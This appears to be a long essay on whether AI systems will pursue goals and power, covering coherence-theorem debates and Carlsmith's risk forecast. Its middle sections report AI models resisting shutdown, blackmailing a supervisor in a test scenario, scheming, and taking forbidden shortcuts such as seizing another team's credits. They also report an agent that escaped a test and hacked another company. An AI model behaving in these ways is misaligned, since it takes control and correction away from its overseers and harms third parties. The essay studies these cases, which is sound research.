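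The test is strict, however. A model passes only if the rate at which it chooses the rung over the alligator never falls across six steps. If each step had an independent 8 percent chance of a fall, the model would pass only 61 percent of the time. A model can also fail without having a preference cycle. If it picks one rung over the alligator in 95 percent of trials and the next rung in 90 percent, it fails, although it prefers both to the alligator. A model that always saves the alligator passes, even if it ignores the ladder. Models may therefore rank very different outcomes consistently and still respond unreliably to small improvements, so both studies can be right.

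*Utility Engineering* shows that a system can answer questions roughly as if it had a utility function, even if nobody gave it one. We can't infer the cause from the trend with scale, because larger models usually differ from smaller ones in their training too. In *Incoherent Values?*, a version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text passed tests of consistency 10.1 percent of the time, while the version with further training passed at least 70 percent. Much of the consistency may therefore come from post-training. But a consistent ranking of outcomes is not enough for goal-directedness, and these studies mostly measured models' answers rather than their actions.

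### Random errors and systematic errors

"Incoherence" has a different meaning in Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a research programme at Anthropic. Suppose one delivery drone always lands three metres east of the doorstep. Another lands three metres east half the time and three metres west the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the first drone's error is systematic, while the second drone's landings average out to the doorstep. Statisticians split such errors into two parts:

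error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by error, so it is 0 for the first drone and 1 for the second. This measure is unrelated to the axioms of expected utility theory, since the second drone could have perfectly consistent preferences and err only because its rudder is loose.

The researchers gave several models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, but this doesn't fully explain the result. When they compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long ones were about as accurate, but their errors were more random.

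The results for model size were mixed. In Qwen3, a family of open models, larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The reply *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that this conclusion depends on confusing the technical and ordinary meanings of "incoherent". A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of almost 1, but is hardly ever wrong. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent by this measure. The critic also thinks that in most of the experiments, errors either became more systematic as models got larger or showed no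 change.

The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" because the original word had caused confusion. One author still defended the main inference, arguing that the effect of longer reasoning is robust and that companies train models to make fewer errors, not to change the mix of errors. The author and the critic also disagreed about the paper's counting argument that systems that optimise a fixed objective make up a vanishingly small part of all possible systems of their general type. The critic replied that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English. The author agreed, and said the point was only that developers have to work to get any such property.

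The effect of longer reasoning shows something about how the tested models fail, but it is much weaker evidence about whether future systems will have goals of their own. Most of the tasks had known right answers, so "bias" largely means getting a science question or a program wrong in the same way each time. The author pointed out that a scheming model's failures would count as bias, since it would consistently achieve something we don't want. But a scheming model that behaved well throughout the test would produce no failures to count.

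### Models that avoid being switched off

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

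The rates of resistance depended heavily on the instructions. When the user told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2 percent. According to *The Law of Stop*, most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the developer's standing instructions than when it was in the user's message.

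A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how they ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version:

| What the instructions say | Runs in which Gemini complies at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (they don't mention shutdown in advance) | 7% |
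| A shutdown message may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before everything else, and the model should keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, but shutdown means that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Solve the problems first, then shut down | 100% |

The team used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting a model as not complying if it looked through some files before it complied. With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs. A perfect score doesn't prove that resistance is impossible. If Gemini resisted 0.3 percent of the time, 1,000 runs would still have a 5 percent chance of showing no resistance.

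Google DeepMind concluded that the models were trying to finish the job, not to survive. A commenter replied that avoiding shutdown to achieve a goal is how instrumental convergence is supposed to work. On this view, the clearer instructions only outweighed the models' reason for avoiding shutdown, and developers can't write such instructions for every harmful shortcut.

One of the researchers answered by distinguishing a narrow form of instrumental reasoning from a general one. In the narrow form, a model avoids shutdown because being shut down would interrupt its current task. In the general form, training has made the model inclined to preserve itself whatever its task. The researcher thought the narrow form was enough to explain the results. The commenter saw no real difference between the two, because a model needs only more reasoning to conclude that staying on helps with many tasks.

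All the models tested shut down without resistance once the problems were solved, so in their case the last row of the table supports the researcher. They persisted within a job, like the removal firm, and showed no sign of a goal that outlasted it. The commenter also expects training on longer tasks to strengthen this kind of reasoning, but these experiments didn't test that claim about selection.

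Models might also avoid shutdown for reasons that have little to do with their tasks. Researchers at the University of California found that models acted to keep other models running (Fortune, 2026). They suggest that the models may be imitating how people protect one another, or may be generally averse to harming other agents. If so, a model might protect itself or others out of habit, without working out that survival serves a goal. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to separate self-preservation from conflicting instructions by looking for logical inconsistencies in models' decisions.

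### Scenarios built to produce the behaviour

In a better-known test, researchers gave Claude 4 fictional emails from which it could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The obvious objection is that the researchers wrote a story containing both a threat to the model and a secret it could use in response.

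An artificial scenario can show that a model is capable of attempting blackmail, but the result can't be used to forecast how often models will do so, because researchers can make blackmail more or less common by rewriting the emails. *The Law of Stop* adds that models often suspect they are in a test, and that nobody knows how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. In Google DeepMind's experiment, in a third of the runs where Gemini didn't comply at once, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

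Thorstad grants that the shutdown experiments suggest that some resistance by future systems is likely if nobody intervenes, but denies that they show systems would resist when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe. The models were solving maths problems, with nothing harmful at stake, and with clearer instructions only one of the 13, Grok 4, still had a serious problem. These are fair reasons not to predict catastrophe from the results, but they are less reassuring about the trend, because without those instructions the three most capable models resisted almost every time.

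*SchemeArena* (2026) shows that scheming depends heavily on the prompt. When given an explicit long-term goal, four models schemed in 74 to 81 percent of cases, and adding pressure to succeed made little further difference. These rates apply only to models that have such a goal, so a forecast also needs the probability that a model will have one. If 1 percent of agents had such a goal and schemed 75 percent of the time, while the others never did, fewer than 1 percent of agents would scheme in a given case.

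In *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues (2026) tested agents in four realistic settings and found almost no scheming without special prompts. The one exception, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, schemed 3 percent of the time in one setting. The researchers could produce high rates by adding text designed to encourage agents to act independently and pursue goals. Text taken from the instructions of real AI products rarely had this effect.

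### Shortcuts in ordinary office work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the most informative test of both frequency and causes. It covers ten models and seven tasks that an AI agent might do at work, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget. Each task had an official route and a shortcut. In the cloud task, the shortcut was to take credits from another team without approval. Other shortcuts involved disabling shutdown controls or using someone else's account. Each model did every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs.

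Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. The conditions changed one thing at a time, so they also tell us something about why:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| The rules forbid the shortcut, and the official route works | 4 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| The rules are vague about the shortcut | 14 |
| The rules allow the shortcut | 17 |
| The rules allow the shortcut, but it doesn't help with the task | 1 |
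| The rules forbid the shortcut, and the official route doesn't work | 37 |

Models rarely took a shortcut that didn't help, even when the rules allowed it, and they broke the rules most often when they couldn't finish otherwise. This is good evidence that models take shortcuts partly because the shortcuts help them complete the task. Telling models that success was critical had no effect. In one budget task where the official route left a shortfall of 500 credits, GLM-5.1 moved the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

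The differences between models were just as large. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in about 17 percent of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it in 168 runs each. So a model can be good at office work without taking whatever helps it finish. The test doesn't show which part of the models' training made the difference, and seven tasks are too few to assume that the same models would do well elsewhere.

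Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that a model suspected it was being tested in only 11 runs, though a model may notice without mentioning it. They warn against treating their rates as estimates of risk in real use, because the tasks were short and had no lasting consequences. They found no direct evidence that models were planning strategically against their users. But even a low rate can matter at scale. If a company ran 10,000 such tasks under the first condition in the table, about 190 would involve a forbidden shortcut.

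### The agent that left its test

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its agents had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the incident that Levine described. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI was measuring how well two models could exploit known software flaws. The company had loosened the safeguards that normally prevent dangerous hacking, and the agent tried to get the test's hidden answers. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. It found no evidence of changes to its public models.

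Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher, denied that the agent had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He thought it had cheated to get a good score. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was the right word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

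Woodward and Hobbhahn disagree less than their wording suggests, since neither claims that the agent had developed a malicious goal of its own. They differ over whether its task was simply to get a high score or to get one within limits any employee would have understood. Both readings fit the pattern in the office tasks, where models broke rules to finish what someone had asked them to do.

The incident shows that models can cross such lines outside fictional scenarios. OpenAI had set out to provoke hacking inside the test, but not outside it. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher who previously worked at Meta, said that companies had been running tests like this for years and that the difference now was the models' capability. We can't tell from the incident how often this happens, because nobody outside these companies knows how many tests they ran or whether milder cases went unnoticed.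 *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the incident showed a need for better alignment, stronger protections during tests and closer monitoring.

### Low risk because of limited capabilities

To judge how likely present models are to cause a catastrophe, we need to consider both what they can do and what they tend to do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments of this risk. In the one covered by METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible".

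In an October 2026 review, METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but attributed this mainly to their limited capabilities. A risk that is low for that reason can rise as models become more capable, even if their goals stay the same.

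## How much a failed proof should change a forecast

The shutdown tests and the office tasks don't depend on any theorem about rational choice, so a forecaster who learns that a proof has failed still has their other evidence. How far their forecast should fall depends on how much it relied on the proof.

Take someone who gives a 60 percent chance that a certain proof is sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. The conclusion is that advanced AI systems will pursue long-range goals. If the proof is unsound, this person thinks other evidence still supports the conclusion at 50 percent. Their forecast is

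0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

When a critic finds a fatal gap in the proof, the forecast drops to 0.5. It would drop to 0 only if the critic proved the conclusion false, which is much harder than finding a gap.

If *p* is the chance that the proof is sound and *q* is the chance that the conclusion is true if the proof is unsound, then refuting the proof lowers the forecast from *p* + (1 − *p*)*q* to *q*. The fall is *p*(1 − *q*), so it is largest for people who trusted the proof and had little other reason to believe the conclusion.

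| Chance that the proof is sound | Chance of the conclusion if it isn't | Forecast before the refutation | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 91% | 10% |
| 60% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% | 91% | 90% |

The people in the first and last rows begin with the same forecast, but one should give it up and the other should barely adjust it, so we can't tell from a forecast alone how much a refutation should change it. If the refutation is doubtful, the forecast should fall less. Someone in the second row who now gives the proof a 30 percent chance of being sound should move to 65 percent.

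Shah similarly wrote, in a comment under Grace's article, that the rebuttal of the coherence argument should not "in isolation" strongly change anyone's probability that people will build goal-directed systems, but that it limits which arguments they can give for that probability. Anyone who had reasoned "VNM [von Neumann–Morgenstern] theorem, therefore 99%" should probably become less confident. But Shah didn't expect that people had reasoned like this, so it wasn't obvious how their probabilities should change.

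### When the other evidence loses weight too

One could argue for lowering the forecast by more. If the best-known argument for a conclusion turns out to fail after people have repeated it for years, those who accepted it may have been careless about the other arguments too.

Suppose these people are equally likely to be careful or careless. If they are careful, their favourite proof has a 90 percent chance of being sound, and their other arguments support the conclusion at 70 percent. If they are careless, both figures are 30 percent. The averages are 60 and 50 percent, as in the original example. But the proof is seven times as likely to fail if they are careless, so once it fails, the chance that they are careful drops from 50 to 12.5 percent. The probability of the conclusion is then

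0.125 × 0.7 + 0.875 × 0.3 = 0.35.

The forecast should now fall to 35 percent instead of 50, and it should have started at 74 percent instead of 80. The forecaster left out what a failure would imply about everything else, which matters because *q* has to be the chance of the conclusion *given that the proof has failed*.

How much a failed proof should change a forecast depends on what the proof has in common with the other arguments for that forecast. The theorems about power and the counting argument for schemers both predict what training will produce from the share of possible goals that would lead to a given behavior, so both are weaker if that share is a poor guide. The shutdown experiments don't rely on that assumption. An argument can also become the best known because it is short and sounds rigorous, and then its failure tells us little about the longer, messier ones.

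How much a forecast should change also depends on how the proof failed. Shah's example of a twitching robot shows that a conclusion doesn't follow from the axioms, but it isn't evidence about what companies will build. If a proof fails because one of its premises about real systems is false, that fact may be direct evidence against the conclusion.

### A forecast with six premises

Many forecasts about AI don't contain a proof. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is roughly an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power. Carlsmith gives each of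 its six premises a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. The short labels below come from Thorstad.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| *Possibility*: building such systems becomes possible and affordable. | 65% | 65% |
| *Incentives*: there are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| *Alignment difficulty*: it is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
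| *Power-seeking*: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| *Disempowerment*: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| *Catastrophe*: that loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each number. His doubt about incentives is mainly that collections of specialised systems may do most of the work, as Drexler suggested. His doubt about power-seeking is partly that he expects smaller failures to serve as warnings. His figure for disempowerment is low because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the end of human control.

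The total was about 5 percent when the report came out in April 2021. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that it had risen to more than 10 percent. He describes all these numbers as unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent.

None of the six premises is a theorem, and Carlsmith set out to avoid relying on the idea that AI systems maximise a utility function. The failure of the coherence argument is therefore little reason to lower this forecast. Changing the probability of one premise changes the total in proportion, as long as the other probabilities stay the same. Treating the power-seeking premise as certain raises the total from 5.1 to 7.9 percent, and halving its probability lowers the total to 2.6 percent. The first premise has the same probability as the power-seeking premise, 65 percent, so someone who thinks progress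 since 2021 has made it certain should also raise the total to 7.9 percent.

A forecaster might still have used a proof to support one of the premises. Suppose they put power-seeking at 65 percent because they gave a proof of it a 20 percent chance of being sound and thought the premise about 56 percent likely without the proof. If the proof fails, the premise drops to 56 percent and the overall forecast drops from 5.1 to 4.4 percent.

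### What Thorstad's challenges touch

Thorstad argues that the usual defences of two premises, alignment difficulty and power-seeking, appeal to instrumental convergence. A good objection to instrumental convergence could therefore lower the probability of both premises. Halving each would cut the overall probability to a quarter, or about 1.3 percent.

Part of Thorstad's 2026 paper addresses the informal argument that developers will deploy misaligned systems and that these will seek catastrophic amounts of power. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but not dangerous. To seek catastrophic amounts of power, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or so much weight to something else that it outweighed that harm. Known failures of training are much milder. For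 example, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks a system trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make such a mistake, since any current language model can explain why collecting the keys is wrong.

The other three challenges concern the theorem of Turner and colleagues:

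| Challenge | Premises it touches | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Known training failures are too mild. | Alignment difficulty and power-seeking | A probability |
| *Premise shifting*: the theorem is about avoiding shutdown. | Power-seeking, which it leaves without support | The use of a proof |
| *Threat durability*: adding Dreamland reverses the count. | Alignment difficulty or power-seeking | The use of a proof |
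| *Motivational inertness*: rearranging an agent's values tells us little about what it will do. | Power-seeking | The step from a proof to a probability |

On premise shifting, Thorstad points out that resistance to shutdown mainly helps defend the disempowerment premise. If people object that we could switch off a system that was trying to take over, the theorem suggests that the system would resist, but it doesn't show that the system would try to take over.

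Dreamland is a network of states where an agent only counts sheep. If agents really would retire there, the example weakens the alignment difficulty premise. If they wouldn't, it weakens the theorem's support for the power-seeking premise.

The last challenge is that developers who got a shutdown-seeking agent might seem lucky, since most rearrangements of its values would make it avoid shutdown. Thorstad answers that they were lucky only if training could easily have produced those rearranged values, which the theorem doesn't address.

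None of these challenges shows an error in the mathematics. Someone who based their confidence in power-seeking on the theorem should rely on their other evidence instead, as in the first calculation. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish that a wide range of agents would probably pursue catastrophic power. Carlsmith's premise requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power, which can be likely even when any given system probably won't. A reader could therefore accept all three challenges and still keep the 65 percent figure.

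The informal challenge is a more direct reason to lower the forecast, because it concerns what trained systems are like. But a system that can explain a mistake can still make it. In the office tasks, some models took shortcuts that the rules clearly forbade.

### Whether multiplying makes the risk look too small

Some critics object to the whole method, including Yudkowsky, who calls it the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50 percent chance, or about 2 percent overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74 percent. Yudkowsky allows that a low forecast might have been reasonable at the start, but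 thinks Silver reached it in a way that commonly goes wrong.

One common mistake is to judge a later stage without taking in what the earlier ones would have revealed. We can see the effect in the fourth and fifth of Carlsmith's premises. Suppose that, once the first three hold, governments and companies are equally likely to be careless or careful. If they are careless, power-seeking has a 90 percent chance and disempowerment then has a 70 percent chance. If they are careful, the figures are 40 and 10 percent. The averages are 65 and 40 percent, the same as Carlsmith's numbers, and multiplying them gives 26 percent. But the chance that both happen is

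(0.9 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.335.

A trillion dollars of damage would be evidence of carelessness, so a forecaster who assumes that damage has happened should raise the probability of disempowerment from 40 to about 52 percent. The combined probability of the six premises would then be 6.6 percent instead of 5.1. Carlsmith meant each number to take the earlier premises into account, but he warns that this is difficult to do properly.

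People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so splitting an argument into more stages lowers the final estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares notes that six steps at 50 percent each give 1.6 percent, while three give 12.5 percent, and worries that Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate is mostly a product of this habit. Soares's own probabilities for a three-premise version, 85, 95 and 95 percent, give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Soares's quick guesses for six premises gave 69 percent, a lower result for the same reason, even though Soares was watching for the problem.

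The third mistake is to forget that there may be several routes to the same outcome. The formula for a failed proof applies here too, with "all six premises hold" in place of "the proof is sound". If there is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe even when at least one premise is false, the total is

0.051 + 0.949 × 0.05 = 0.098,

which is nearly double the original figure. Carlsmith says that the product is only a lower bound. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In reply to Soares, Carlsmith doubted that they make up anywhere near half of the risk. If they did make up half, the total would be about 10 percent.

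Soares recommends also writing out what *survival* requires. In one illustration, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival is 22.5 percent. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive even if not all three hold. A 30 percent chance of survival in those cases would raise the total to 46 percent, so an argument for doom can leave out routes to survival just as easily as an argument for safety can leave out routes to doom.

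Multiplying probabilities isn't a fallacy in itself, since some outcomes do require many things to happen. Carlsmith's example is being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds of reviving frozen bodies. Kaufman replied that the estimate did take earlier steps into account and left out other routes because they were much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had been useful, before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research project, who said that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

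The number of steps also doesn't explain most of the gap between Carlsmith and Soares. In his three-premise version, Carlsmith assigns 65 percent to the systems being possible, 35 percent to alignment being much harder and 20 percent to catastrophe following, which multiply to about 5 percent. Replacing only the first number with Soares's raises the result to 6 percent, replacing only the second raises it to 12 percent, and replacing only the third raises it to 22 percent. Their largest disagreement is therefore about whether people could stop misaligned systems after deploying them.

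## How "not required" comes to be read as "will not happen"

When a proof that something must happen fails, we should become less confident that it will happen only as far as our confidence relied on the proof. But readers often treat the rebuttal as a forecast that it will not happen. Shah's 2018 post on the coherence argument is a good example, because people have argued about it in public ever since. Shah denied that theorems about rational choice show that an intelligent system must have goals. Readers have repeatedly taken this to mean that such systems will not have goals.

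### What Shah denied and what Shah expected

Near the beginning of *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah separates two claims: that we can infer that an agent has goals merely from knowing that it is intelligent, and that humans are particularly likely to build agents with goals. Shah argues against only the first and leaves the second to the next post in the series. Shah also agrees "wholeheartedly" that nobody would build an intelligent version of the twitching robot.

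The next post, on what humans will build, appeared on 5 January 2019, about a month later. Until then, readers had the argument that goals are not required, but no forecast of whether AI systems would have them. The first post also ends hopefully, suggesting that we could try to build systems that maximise a utility function and have no goals. This is a claim about what is possible, but a reader who wants reassurance can easily read it as a prediction about AI. One early commenter worried that people would conclude that powerful processes are safe as long as they don't look like the ones we already consider dangerous.

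The discussion took place on LessWrong, a forum whose users reassess older posts in a yearly review. The review of posts from 2018 ended in January 2020. One reviewer, who worked at the same research centre as Shah, was alarmed by goal-directed AI but still recommended the post because it "constrains the types of valid arguments" for that alarm. The reviewer considered the main argument proved but the title "arguably less true". Some coherence arguments start from a premise such as "nobody will give me limitless money for nothing", which already implies some sort of goal. Shah wondered whether to say "coherence theorems" instead, and added that someone might well give limitless money to a person they trusted to use it better.

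In a review of the post, Shah called the phrase about constraining arguments exactly right. The post said that the arguments for AI risk rested on intuitions rather than theorems, not that they were wrong. Shah still thought people were likely to build goal-directed agents. Shah also worried about readers who saw the post in isolation, some of whom objected that economic pressure would favour goal-directed AI. That objection is compatible with the post, and the next post discusses it. Shah saw no way to prevent this misreading other than attaching the neighbouring posts.

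Another reviewer thought Shah wanted to solve the problem of AI safety by doing without goal-directed systems. Shah replied that this might have been true in 2018, though it probably wasn't, and that it certainly wasn't true any more. In 2018 Shah had expected that scaling up deep reinforcement learning alone wouldn't lead to general AI. Shah now thought that approach had more of a chance, and so thought it more likely that powerful systems would have goals. The post didn't need correcting, because it didn't include an estimate of how likely that was.

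Shah gave a different answer to the reviewer who called part of the post "wildly misleading". He said that this reviewer wasn't in the intended audience, and that the post would naturally feel misleading to anyone who found its point too obvious to state. Such a reader already knows that the theorems alone don't prove AI risk. When someone says so anyway, the reader looks for a more interesting claim behind the statement, and the obvious candidate is that the risk is low.

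### Grace and Shah find that they agree

In a reply published in March 2021, Grace objected that Shah's whole argument was about logical implication, when changes in probability seem to matter more. Coherence arguments can be important without ruling out any behaviour, as long as they make some behaviour more likely. Grace also considered that Shah might have meant to argue only about what is logically possible.

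That guess was close. Shah answered that Grace was mistaken about which view the post attacked, and that most readers might be making the same mistake. Grace then restated Shah's position and asked if that was right, and Shah said it basically was. Once Grace had separated weak goals from strong ones, the two found they agreed.

Neither had to change a forecast to reach this agreement. Grace then looked for the causes of the confusion. Grace had always understood coherence arguments to be about the step from weak goals to strong ones, so denying that they lead to goal-directed behaviour sounded like denying that step. Grace had also pictured a mixture of agents, only some of which the pressure would affect. The mixture as a whole would still move somewhat towards goals, so a flat "do not imply" seemed wrong. Shah had been asking only whether a particular agent's intelligence guarantees that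 it has goals.

Shah asked for advice on rewording the post because Grace's response was quite common and Shah hadn't found a reliable way to convey the intended point.

### A new title and an old complaint

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested changing the title, which at the time said that coherence arguments "do not imply" goal-directed behaviour. In everyday speech, Bensinger wrote, "imply" tends to be probabilistic, whereas Shah meant the word as mathematicians use it. Bensinger offered three replacements:

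- "Coherence arguments require that the system care about something"
- "Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior"
- "Coherence theorems do not entail goal-directed behavior on their own"

*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* originally had "imply" in its title instead of "entail". The old wording remains in its web address and in the title of Fernandez's December 2019 reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*.

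The new verb in Shah's title helps when the post is listed alongside Grace's. Alignment Forum's *Coherence arguments*, an index of posts on the subject, puts Shah's post directly above Grace's, whose title says that coherence arguments "imply a force" for goal-directed behaviour. With Shah's old title, the two would have seemed to flatly contradict each other. The same index lists "There are no coherence theorems" and "A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem" with only two posts between them, and readers can't tell from either title that the two posts use "coherence theorem" in different senses.

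But changing the verb didn't end the dispute. In 2026 a commenter wrote that the title was false and had misled many people, though the post made a valid point apart from its title. The commenter argued that developers train current systems to do something close to maximising reward, and that this is enough for the argument for goals to work. Shah would not deny that there are strong arguments about systems trained that way.

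Another commenter said the title was good as written. The usual coherence argument starts with an agent that skilfully satisfies its own preferences, whatever they are, and does not require those preferences to concern future outcomes. We could redefine "coherent" to mean "good at bringing about future outcomes", but then goals would follow from the definition and the argument would be partly circular.

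These two disagree about which premises belong to a "coherence argument". The argument makes the conclusion about goals at least probable if it includes the facts about training, but doesn't support that conclusion otherwise. The word "entail" shows how strong a link Shah is denying, but not which premises the link is supposed to start from. Bensinger's third title would have been slightly better, since readers could at least tell from "on their own" that there are other premises.

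### Whether anyone had made the claim

In 2026, when people were bringing up Shah's objection on Twitter again, Yudkowsky asked under the post whether he was missing something or the objection was as bad as it looked. He thought it had "entirely failed to track" what the original argument was about. If he is right, Shah refuted a claim that was not part of that argument.

There is some evidence that Yudkowsky did not think a theorem had settled the matter. In a 2019 discussion of Ngo's essay, a commenter pointed to an Arbital entry in which Yudkowsky distinguishes powerful agents from highly optimised ones and describes how someone might create a powerful system that doesn't look like a maximiser. In the same entry, he gives a 75 percent probability that any agent powerful enough to matter for human survival will have been under strong, general pressure to improve.

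Shah was surprised by this, but would still bet at even odds on having understood the gist of Yudkowsky's view. Shah also said that the series of posts had never mentioned Yudkowsky by name. Shah had linked to his essays because they best explained a view that seemed common among people working on AI safety, and thought the view deserved a rebuttal whoever held it. In the later review, Shah added that it didn't matter whether the claim was in those essays and talks, because readers came away with it.

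In a May 2026 post, one writer also recalled that about ten years earlier people very commonly argued from "useful AIs can't be exploited" to "useful AIs will be dangerous maximisers", and that questioning this got a chilly reception. The writer wasn't sure how common the argument still was, but expected many people on the edge of the field to have some version of it in their heads.

These recollections come from people who disagreed with the argument, and nobody appears to have surveyed its supporters. They seem to be good enough evidence that some people believed the argument, but not of how many did. Both sides could well be right, as with the talk that mentioned the AI's "objects of concern" only in passing. If an audience forgets such a remark and remembers only the theorem, the speaker will think that anyone who rebuts what the audience remembers is attacking a straw man.

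### Eight quotations and a second disputed title

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems*, published in February 2023, got a similar reception. Thornley, posting as EJT, began by calling coherence arguments a "moderately important" part of the basic case for existential risk from AI. One critic called the title "straightforwardly wrong", because the theorems Thornley discusses are real and obviously relevant to coherence.

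The critic compared it to a post called "There are no voting impossibility theorems". Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Someone could point out that those conditions don't always hold and then accuse everyone who mentions Arrow's theorem of an error, which would justifiably annoy people who study voting. Another commenter replied that this person would have a point if people were citing the theorem to show that important elections must go badly. It would then be fair to ask whether the theorem's conditions apply, and whether a method such as approval voting, where voters tick every candidate they find acceptable, works much better than those people expect. The commenter admitted that the comparison was imperfect, because we know approval voting works decently and have no comparable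 example of a safe advanced AI.

When the critic asked who had ever defined coherence theorems as Thornley did, Thornley answered with eight quotations from writing on AI. One is the opening of Shah's 2018 post, where Shah tells readers that if they deviate from the theory, they "must be executing a dominated strategy". That claim is an overstatement, which Shah repeated while introducing a rebuttal of a different overstatement.

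The quotations show that people claimed a theorem for statement 2 of the chain, that agents must maximise expected utility if they avoid sure losses. They don't show that anyone claimed a theorem for statement 3, that maximisers must have goals, which was Shah's target. The objection that nobody made the claim being answered is therefore much weaker against Thornley than against Shah.

Thornley's better defence was that the disputed premise is false whatever we call the theorems. This suggests that the title could have named the missing result and avoided the argument about terminology.

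One commenter asked people to say which of several claims they were defending. One was only that some theorems are relevant to whether agents are coherent. Another was that the theorems, together with certain facts, make it highly probable that future AI systems will optimise utility functions. The commenter asked anyone defending the second claim to describe those facts, and said that a detailed account of them would answer most of Thornley's post. Another participant said the standard prediction was that AI systems would be coherent enough in practice that nobody could rely on their incoherence to shut them down, and that it had never been perfect coherence.

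### From a failed argument to an unreliable author

The first commenter in that discussion said that, if Thornley was right, it was informative that Yudkowsky could write with such confidence, and such disdain for those who disagreed, and still be wrong.

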